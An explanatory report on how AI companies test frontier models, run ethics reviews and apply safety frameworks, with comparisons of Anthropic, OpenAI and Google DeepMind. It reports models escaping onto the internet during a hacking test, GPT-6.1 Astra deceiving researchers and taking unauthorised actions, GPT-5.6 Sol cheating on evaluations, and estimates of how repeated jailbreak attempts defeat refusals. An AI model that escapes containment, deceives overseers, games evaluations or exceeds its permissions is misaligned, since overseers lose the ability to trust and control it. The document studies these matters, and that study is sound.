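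Developers also released models in 2025 without the usual safety documents. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, which it described as experimental, and published the model card (Google's name for a system card) some weeks later. Late publication prevents outsiders from checking the tests before people start using the model, though it doesn't show that the tests themselves were late. In April, OpenAI also added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. This is unusually direct evidence that developers consider competitors, though it concerns safeguards and not the length of tests.

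### Testing in 2026

Complaints about short tests continued in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage limit before they could finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary. Axios did not name the testers who described the shorter periods or the developers they meant.

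Security failures during testing that summer led to a second set of accusations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet during a hacking test and that staff did not notice for weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed speed for this and for similar failures at Anthropic, saying the companies were "not taking the time to do things well". She knows OpenAI, but she had also supported an attempt to remove its chief executive. At least one other cause was a contractor's mistake. Anthropic and Meta both traced incidents to a contractor that had wrongly given models internet access during tests, and a longer test with the same mistake would have been no safer.

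By November, concern had shifted to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described internal debates over whether the companies could release their strongest models at all. Researchers who knew the models feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that staff are worried, but they were describing what might happen, which is not evidence that either company has cut a test short.

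OpenAI launched or updated models five times in 75 days, or about once every 19 days. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company then published an update for Sol and Luna on 7 October, a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Each could still have had more than 19 days of testing, since a company can test several models at once and start long before launch.

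### Releases that waited

OpenAI also postponed releases during these months. On 7 August it said it was delaying Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It used the delay for more safety testing, and when it released the model, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

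At the end of September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar reported that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and that the company had cancelled a launch planned for October.

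These decisions suggest that a company under competitive pressure doesn't always ship. But they came after one of OpenAI's models had hacked another company, and while politicians and state attorneys general were demanding answers. The wait was also fairly short, since OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited as long over a danger that had caused no public trouble.

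There are also signs of deeper testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages before the tests for catastrophic capabilities, and includes sections on evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that models must pass before staff can use them. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in China, Tencent published an 81-page card with independent evaluations for its Hy4 model. Thorbecke calls this a welcome break with the past, and cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Longer reports don't necessarily mean better tests, but detailed descriptions make it easier for critics to examine them.

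### Why days are a poor measure

OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests relies on automation making tests faster without making them weaker. Ten testers who each held 30 conversations a day with a model would need 120 working days, or about six months, to hold 36,000 conversations. A program that runs 3,000 conversations an hour would need 12 hours, and the test would be no weaker if the program asked equally good questions.

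Automation helps less with other parts of the work. People still have to decide what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A trial of whether novices can follow a model's advice in a laboratory takes as long as the laboratory work does. People also have to read the worrying answers, work out what caused them, and repair the model.

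Testers can also begin early. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-4o around weaknesses in earlier versions of the model, so testers had some work to build on in the final week. But the final version may behave differently. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the British institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its release. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed a weakness, which even a month of testing an earlier version would not have confirmed.

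One assessment can cover several releases. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR tried to set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, and asked whether that would be dangerous. If the limit holds, the next model only needs to be checked against it. OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing models frequently, so that it can learn from each small step before taking the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune (2025) that this approach works best when a company releases models very often. On that view, a short interval between models is part of the safety method. But a company that compares each model only with the last may miss a large change that builds up over several small steps.

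In other cases extra time would not produce an answer. METR had deeper access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than to many earlier models, including its private written reasoning and a version without safeguards. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how the evaluators counted cheating (METR, 2026). The horizon was about 11 hours if they counted it as failure and more than 270 hours if they counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Another week would have helped the evaluators less than tests that the model could not cheat on.

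The length of a testing period is less informative than which tests the developer had planned, how many it completed on the final version, how much staff time and computing power it used, and whether any result could still have changed the launch date. By that standard, the warning to OpenAI's board about GPT-4o matters more than the single week of testing.

### Competition or faster technology?

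AI is also improving faster, which could shorten testing even if competition did not increase. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, now double about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled roughly every seven months, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

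The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. How far the trend extends beyond tests is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group, also found faster progress, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times those that OpenAI's models could reliably handle in the company's own work.

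Taking the trend at face value, we can estimate how much the faster pace raises the cost of waiting. If a developer holds a model back for $t$ months while time horizons double every $d$ months, the best models elsewhere improve in the meantime by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

During a six-month wait, the frontier used to advance by a factor of 1.8 and now advances by a factor of 3.2. A developer that wants to fall no further behind than before can therefore wait only about three months. Faster technology could halve testing time even if companies cared no more about being behind, but it would not reduce six months to one week. It also doesn't explain the reports about GPT-4o and o3 well, because they date from 2024 and early 2025, before most of the speed-up. Automation may account for more of the change.

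The two causes are also hard to separate, because a company without rivals would lose much less by waiting. And faster progress doesn't always come from competition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Better models can speed up research even at a company that isn't racing anyone, although competition may be why companies use them so heavily.

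More capable models should, if anything, need longer tests. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. If testing periods shrink while the necessary work grows, either automation has made up the difference or developers are skipping some of the work.

Unexpected announcements of new models by rivals could help to separate these effects. If developers recorded their test plans and launch dates in advance, an investigator could compare how many days they cut from those plans after such an announcement and over similar periods without one. Testing software would not improve in the same week, so if developers cut an average of eight days after announcements and one day otherwise, competition would probably account for about seven. The investigator would still have to find out whether the missing days had contained real tests or only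 slack. The announcement might also change the developer's view of the risk, since withholding a dangerous ability achieves less once another company is selling it.

Nobody outside the companies can determine whether competition has shortened testing without seeing their internal schedules. Staff could supply part of the evidence by recording which tests they dropped, who decided to drop them and what reason that person gave. The accounts of GPT-4o come closest to this, but they explain only how the launch date limited the time for testing, not why OpenAI chose that date.

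## How do companies' ethics reviews work?

Companies check most AI products, such as tools that rank job applicants, summarise meetings or filter posts, mainly through questionnaires, in-house specialists and committees. These products are much less powerful than frontier models, whose severe risks fall under companies' separate safety frameworks. Ethics reviews can deal with unfairness, loss of privacy and many other harms, but the staff who run them often have little power over a launch.

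### Microsoft's reviews, step by step

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns six principles, including fairness and accountability, into requirements for product teams. The company wrote the first version in 2019, and the 2022 version set 17 goals. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewrite that involved more than 80 employees. The new Standard has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and AI that it uses from other companies. It also adds requirements for particular cases, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and emotionally sensitive conversations.

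A review starts with an impact assessment. Under the 2022 Standard, Microsoft told teams to complete it early, typically while they were still defining the product and could easily change the design. Reviewers then read the assessment. More recently, Microsoft has had staff answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply.

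A Microsoft team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI for closer review if the use or foreseeable misuse of its product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft calls these sensitive uses. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission distinguishes them from restricted uses, on which the company sets specific limits, and unsupported uses, which it advises customers to avoid.

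At Microsoft, the office works with the product team to identify risks and choose safeguards. Assessment teams check the test results before release. A council of senior executives oversees the programme, and one of its two leaders is Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and an executive vice-president for AI. In its account of its release reviews, Microsoft does not explain who makes the final decision if the office and a product team disagree.

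Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 cases of sensitive uses, nearly a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. Over 30% of the 450 involved agents or similar autonomous features. Microsoft also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. Elsewhere in its report, it describes these as cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance", so it is hard to tell how closely anyone examined each one.

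The report's case studies describe changes to products. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a sensitive-use review because it can act for its user. The team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised, and had it refuse requests to evaluate an employee's performance. A limited group of customers got it in March 2026, about three months before general release. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, reviewers worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

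Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company claimed to have declined to build and deploy certain applications. Reviews can also lead to general rules. In 2022, Microsoft decided to examine carefully every system said to infer people's emotions (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft chose these examples itself, and its account of the release reviews doesn't include the number of refusals. Even a published refusal rate would need interpretation, because a low rate could mean that reviewers are timid or that teams drop their worst ideas before review.

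### Filling in the form

Suppose a team is building software for a landlord with 20,000 flats. Tenants describe what is broken, and a language model marks each request as urgent, soon or routine. Microsoft (2022) published the template for its impact assessments, and a much shortened version for this product might look like this:

| What the team must describe | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get repair crews to emergencies faster than the present phone queue does |
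| Intended use | Dispatchers see the day's requests in order of urgency |
| People affected | Tenants, neighbours, dispatchers, repair crews |
| Potential benefit | Quicker response to gas leaks and floods |
| Potential harm | The model marks an emergency as routine |
| Fairness | It may misjudge tenants who write in a second language |
| Role of humans | Dispatchers can change any ranking |
| Unsupported use | Identifying tenants who complain a lot |
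| Misuse | Tenants exaggerate to jump the queue |
| Sensitive use? | Yes, because it affects housing services and a mistake could injure someone |
| First ideas for countermeasures | Send every mention of gas straight to a dispatcher; test in six languages |

The fairness question helps a team notice differences that an average hides. Suppose tenants report 1,200 real emergencies a year and the model marks 36 of them as routine, a miss rate of 3%. If 200 of those emergencies are reported by people writing in a second language and the model misses 18 of them, the miss rate is 9% for that group and 1.8% for everyone else.

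But the template has no space to record how likely each harm is or how many people would suffer it. It sets no level of harm at which the team should stop. The planned release dates come near the beginning, before the team has listed any harms. The team doesn't have to record whether it consulted any tenants. At the end, reviewers sign to confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise", not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

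As with the insurer's medical chatbot, the biggest danger may lie outside the software. If the landlord uses the new system as a reason to halve its repair crews, tenants with mould could wait all winter for repairs. The team could list this under potential harms, and Microsoft's separate guide offers further prompts. But thinking of it would take some imagination, and the people filling in the form want to launch the product. Microsoft has rewritten its Standard since it published this template, so teams may now have to answer different questions.

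### An audit by a separate team

One remedy is to have other employees check the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for this kind of internal audit, which they call "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Most of them worked at Google. The audit happens during development, before launch, and has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
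2. Mapping: they work out who built what, interview those people, and start a list of the ways the product could fail. The method, failure modes and effects analysis, comes from safety engineering.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the model and its training data, and can make the product team write any that are missing.
4. Testing: they try to cause the failures on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
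5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. A history file preserves the evidence, so that somebody can later reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues apply the procedure to two invented products. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It works badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where one doesn't smile in formal photographs. The auditors suggest more varied training data and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

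These examples illustrate the method but can't show that it works in a real company with a launch date. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Raji and colleagues also accept that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Another weakness is that their procedure measures a product against the company's own principles, which the company can rewrite.

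### Google's principles and IBM's board

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. A responsible innovation team first assessed proposals, senior specialists advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. By the end of that year, Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews and decided not to offer a general-purpose facial-recognition service for the time being.

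In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and it commits to AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to the list and has to win an argument about risks and benefits instead, which is much harder when a large contract is at stake.

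IBM relies more on a central committee. Its AI Ethics Board consists of senior staff from across the company, and contacts in each business unit assess proposals and refer difficult ones to it. The board considers work for particular customers as well as products. Reuters reported in 2021 that IBM had rejected a customer's request for an advanced facial-recognition system, and that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. So these reviews sometimes lead companies to give up business. Outsiders hear of too few cases to compare how strict the companies are.

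### What happened to the boards and teams

In March 2019, Google also announced an external council of eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it, before its first meeting, and has since relied on internal reviewers. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up its responsible innovation team.

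The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 Axon accepted its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members publicly resigned, which made it hard for Axon to continue, and it paused the project. Axon later set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

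Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers apply the company's principles, and had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. In a recording from an earlier reorganisation, obtained by the technology newsletter Platformer, a vice-president told the team that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, survived and now runs the reviews described above.

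Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. In the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met them. A person reviews the project only in some cases, for example if it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback.

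Meta told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for low-risk decisions and people for "novel or complex issues". But according to Allyn and Bond, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that product managers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people checked the automated decisions. Meta said it audited them. Allyn and Bond say the company wants to move faster partly because of competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others.

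In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He explained that technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025). Meta can't abandon privacy reviews, because they stem from a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Its Irish headquarters was to keep control of decisions about products in the European Union.

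Microsoft also uses questionnaires to sort products, and with thousands of launches a year some sorting is unavoidable. The result depends heavily on the answers. If the team behind the repair software answers that nobody could get hurt because dispatchers can change any ranking, an automated system may accept that. A human reviewer might ask how many requests each dispatcher sees in an hour, to find out whether they have time to check the rankings.

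### Working on an ethics team

Several groups of researchers have interviewed the people who do this work. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for ethics across a company. They found that the role conflicts with three older commitments in Silicon Valley: meritocracy (talented people should decide), technological solutionism (problems have technical fixes) and market fundamentalism (the market determines what is worth doing). For example, an ethics owner who thinks a profitable product shouldn't exist is disagreeing with all three commitments.

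For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked alone on their responsible AI initiatives, and 11 were volunteers with other jobs at their organisations. They most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Product teams measured success in clicks, new users and revenue, so ethics staff struggled to get credit for preventing harm. At a workshop on the study's early findings, several groups wanted employees and committees to be able to veto an AI system.

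Ali and colleagues give the most detail on deadlines. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people connected to AI ethics work and four with other machine-learning staff. Interviewees said that product teams were mostly friendly but resisted anything that might delay a launch, and that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when large changes were expensive. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

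The company's measures of success made this worse. The same intern had to show that a harmful feature would lose the company more money than restricting it would, and never saw evidence strong enough to do so. Engineers who received a fairness test wanted to know what score counted as a pass, but often there was no agreed answer. Some ethics staff avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make "a better product" instead.

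Objecting could also damage a career. One man left his company because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he would have had no protection if he did. Interviewees from marginalised groups often felt the greatest duty to speak up and the greatest risk in doing so. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the internal audit procedure and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, who lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had also helped write the procedure.

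A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments and a committee for sensitive cases, and they usually liked the system. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that ethics staff had often succeeded in spreading standard documents and tools. But their 26 interviewees, all in the United States, lacked authority over products. They were most successful when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a defect. Companies tended not to act on other concerns, such as whether a landlord should use software to justify fewer repairs.

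The interviewees may not be typical. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have been too afraid to talk. These studies are good evidence that launch dates weaken ethics reviews, but they don't compare companies with many rivals to companies with few, so they don't show how much of the hurry comes from competitors.

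### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call much of this "ethics washing", meaning that a company exaggerates its concern for ethics to protect its reputation or keep regulators away. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) applies the charge to principles, ethics councils and in-house ethicists, and argues that talking about "ethics" instead of "politics" narrows the debate about what companies should be allowed to do. Critics can point to companies that announced boards publicly and then ignored or disbanded them, and to Google, which deleted its firmest promises when it saw a competitive reason to do so. When Ali and colleagues informally questioned product managers at large technology companies, six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company.

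The best defense of weak reviews is that they still create records, expertise and grounds for employees to object. Journalists could report the objections to Bard because Google's reviewers had written them down. Reviewers learn how their company's products fail, and can advise other teams or testify to a legislature. An engineer can also make a stronger objection by pointing to an unmet requirement than by citing a bad feeling about a product.

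Ali and colleagues similarly reject the idea that ethics staff are only for show, because some of the staff's proposals change products. But whether this happens depends too much on who is on the product team. Automation may weaken this argument. Meta's questionnaires still produce records, but many of the people who would have read the answers and objected are no longer part of the review.

A weak review can also do harm if it convinces customers or legislators that someone independent has checked a product. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on who sees the results. The public learned of the warnings about Bard only because someone leaked them, and of Axon's vote only because board members were willing to resign. Companies could make disclosure less dependent on luck by publishing how many products their reviewers changed, how many they rejected, and how many went on sale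 over their objections.

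## How does a developer judge whether a powerful model is safe to release?

A frontier developer judges the most severe risks using a safety framework that it has committed to in advance. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

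### One risk from start to finish

Companies differ on the details, but most follow roughly the same procedure. The procedure is easiest to explain with a single risk, and the example here is biological weapons.

The company first decides which severe risks to assess. A risk left off this list gets no threshold, so the company's framework doesn't require it to act on that risk. For each listed risk, the company then describes how the harm could happen, which developers call a threat model. For example, someone with a science degree but little laboratory experience might use a chatbot to help obtain a known virus, grow it and release it. Testers choose tests to fit the threat model, so if it covers only a lone beginner, they may never measure how much the AI model helps a trained team.

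Next comes the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers can measure help only against what people could do without the model. Developers call the difference uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with baseline tools})$$

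For the risk that a model helps beginners make known weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, while Anthropic uses those available in 2023. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. If 1% of would-be attackers would succeed with the 2023 tools, 4% with a rival's current model and 5% with the new model, the uplift is four percentage points over the 2023 tools but only one over the rival's model.

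The developer then tests the model, usually including a version without safeguards. Experts question it, people try to write plans with its help, and software runs batches of smaller tasks. The scores alone don't establish whether the model "significantly helps" anyone, so Anthropic decides what score on each test it would consider notable. Somebody still has to judge how closely the test resembles the threat.

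If the model is over the threshold, or too close to tell, the company adds safeguards and asks testers to get past them. The testers produce a list of weaknesses to fix and an estimate of how often attacks succeed. A few weeks of testing may not be enough, since real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

The company now has to judge the remaining risk. At Anthropic, specialists set out their assessment in a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak points in it. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Anthropic publishes a version of the report with some passages removed. It produces these reports every three to six months, and uses system cards to explain how a new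 model changes the risk assessment. At any step, the company may have to return to an earlier one, if there is time before the launch. OpenAI's testers barely had that time with GPT-4o.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the frameworks of the three best-known developers. The column for Google DeepMind follows METR's account from December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
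|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Thresholds | One for each risk | Two for each risk: High (significantly increases an existing danger) and Critical (creates a new kind of danger) | "Critical Capability Levels": the least ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route |
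| When the company tests | Before major releases, on several versions from training; also for regular Risk Reports and for riskier internal models | Before release, and during development | At set points; most companies choose before release, during training and after release |
| What follows a crossing | Safeguards against weapons; public analysis of the risk; much stronger security and monitoring for automated research | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Better protection against theft and misuse; conditions for halting release or development |

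Anthropic is the only one of the three without a threshold for hacking. METR listed cyber operations among the risks in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI has a second document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also plans to revise its main framework. In August 2026, it announced a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that would combine safeguards for training and release.

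More frequent tests aren't always better. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it found that teams were rushing to keep up and had too little time to improve their methods. The most recent evaluations before the change had been three days late because the testers wanted longer to find out what the model could do.

Among the wider group of twelve companies, METR looked for nine common elements. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine policies set capability thresholds and nine give conditions for halting a release, but only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Elon Musk's xAI and the coding company Magic set thresholds but don't make that commitment. They also rely more than most on numerical benchmark scores, so a test that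 doesn't draw out a model's full abilities could mislead them badly. METR's count doesn't show whether companies keep these commitments.

A few policies also cover harms other than catastrophes. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and the chipmaker NVIDIA covers large-scale discrimination. Those two policies might apply to a biased tenant-repair system, though neither has capability thresholds in METR's sense.

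### Unable to do harm, or unable to get past the safeguards

A developer can argue that a frontier model is safe to release because the model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. If that is true, it doesn't matter much who uses the model or whether someone steals the weights. To support the argument, testers give the model a task that any model with that ability could do. They can rule out the danger if the model fails, but they learn much less if it succeeds, because a real attack may involve a dozen harder steps.

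This argument becomes weaker as models improve. Testers have to replace each task that a model masters with a harder one, which takes longer to build and grade. Eventually they run out of tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous activity. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

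Two months later, Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on every task in Anthropic's research suite, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to show that the model was safe. It then surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also measured how fast its models were improving and found that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the data.

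Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, such as a doubling of the pace of progress. The main reason was that staff who used the model every day saw it make mistakes that a good researcher would not. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the recent advances, who said AI had helped them little, but it could not publish the details, so outsiders had to take this largely on trust. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, since research also needs computing power. The company was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

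The alternative is to accept that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will contain it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

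Astra qualified. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file.

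OpenAI nevertheless released Astra widely two days after announcing this rating, because its framework allows a Critical model to go on sale if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

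$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

OpenAI therefore adds other layers, including filters and monitoring that can interrupt a task. If these stopped 95% of whatever passed the first layer, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would fall to about 8%. But real attempts aren't independent. One trick may defeat several layers at once, but an account that keeps trying may be noticed and lose access.

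The argument from safeguards also depends on keeping the model on the company's servers. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has to rely mostly on the model being unable to cause serious harm, which is becoming harder to establish.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case makes a developer write out the whole argument. It starts with a claim that has to be true for the release to be acceptable, then divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For the biological weapon, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the model has the ability, this depends on at least three further claims:

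- users can't reliably get past the safeguards;
- the company will quickly notice and fix any new way round them;
- nobody will steal the weights.

A good refusal score supports only the first claim. A reader of a system card full of test results might not notice how little evidence there is for the other two, but a safety case makes the gap obvious. A safety case also discourages overconfidence, because a company that is 95% sure of each claim, on independent grounds, should be only about 86% sure that all three are true.

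Anthropic's policy has moved towards this approach. In October 2024, the company replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. The current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For misaligned AI, it says the argument can begin with the limits of the model's abilities. As those limits become harder to rely on, the developer should add restrictions on what the model can access, monitoring, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

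This flexibility also lets a company adjust its argument until the conclusion suits the launch. It is harder to reinterpret a failed test that the company chose in advance. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview involved both kinds of argument, as well as a danger for which its policy had no threshold.

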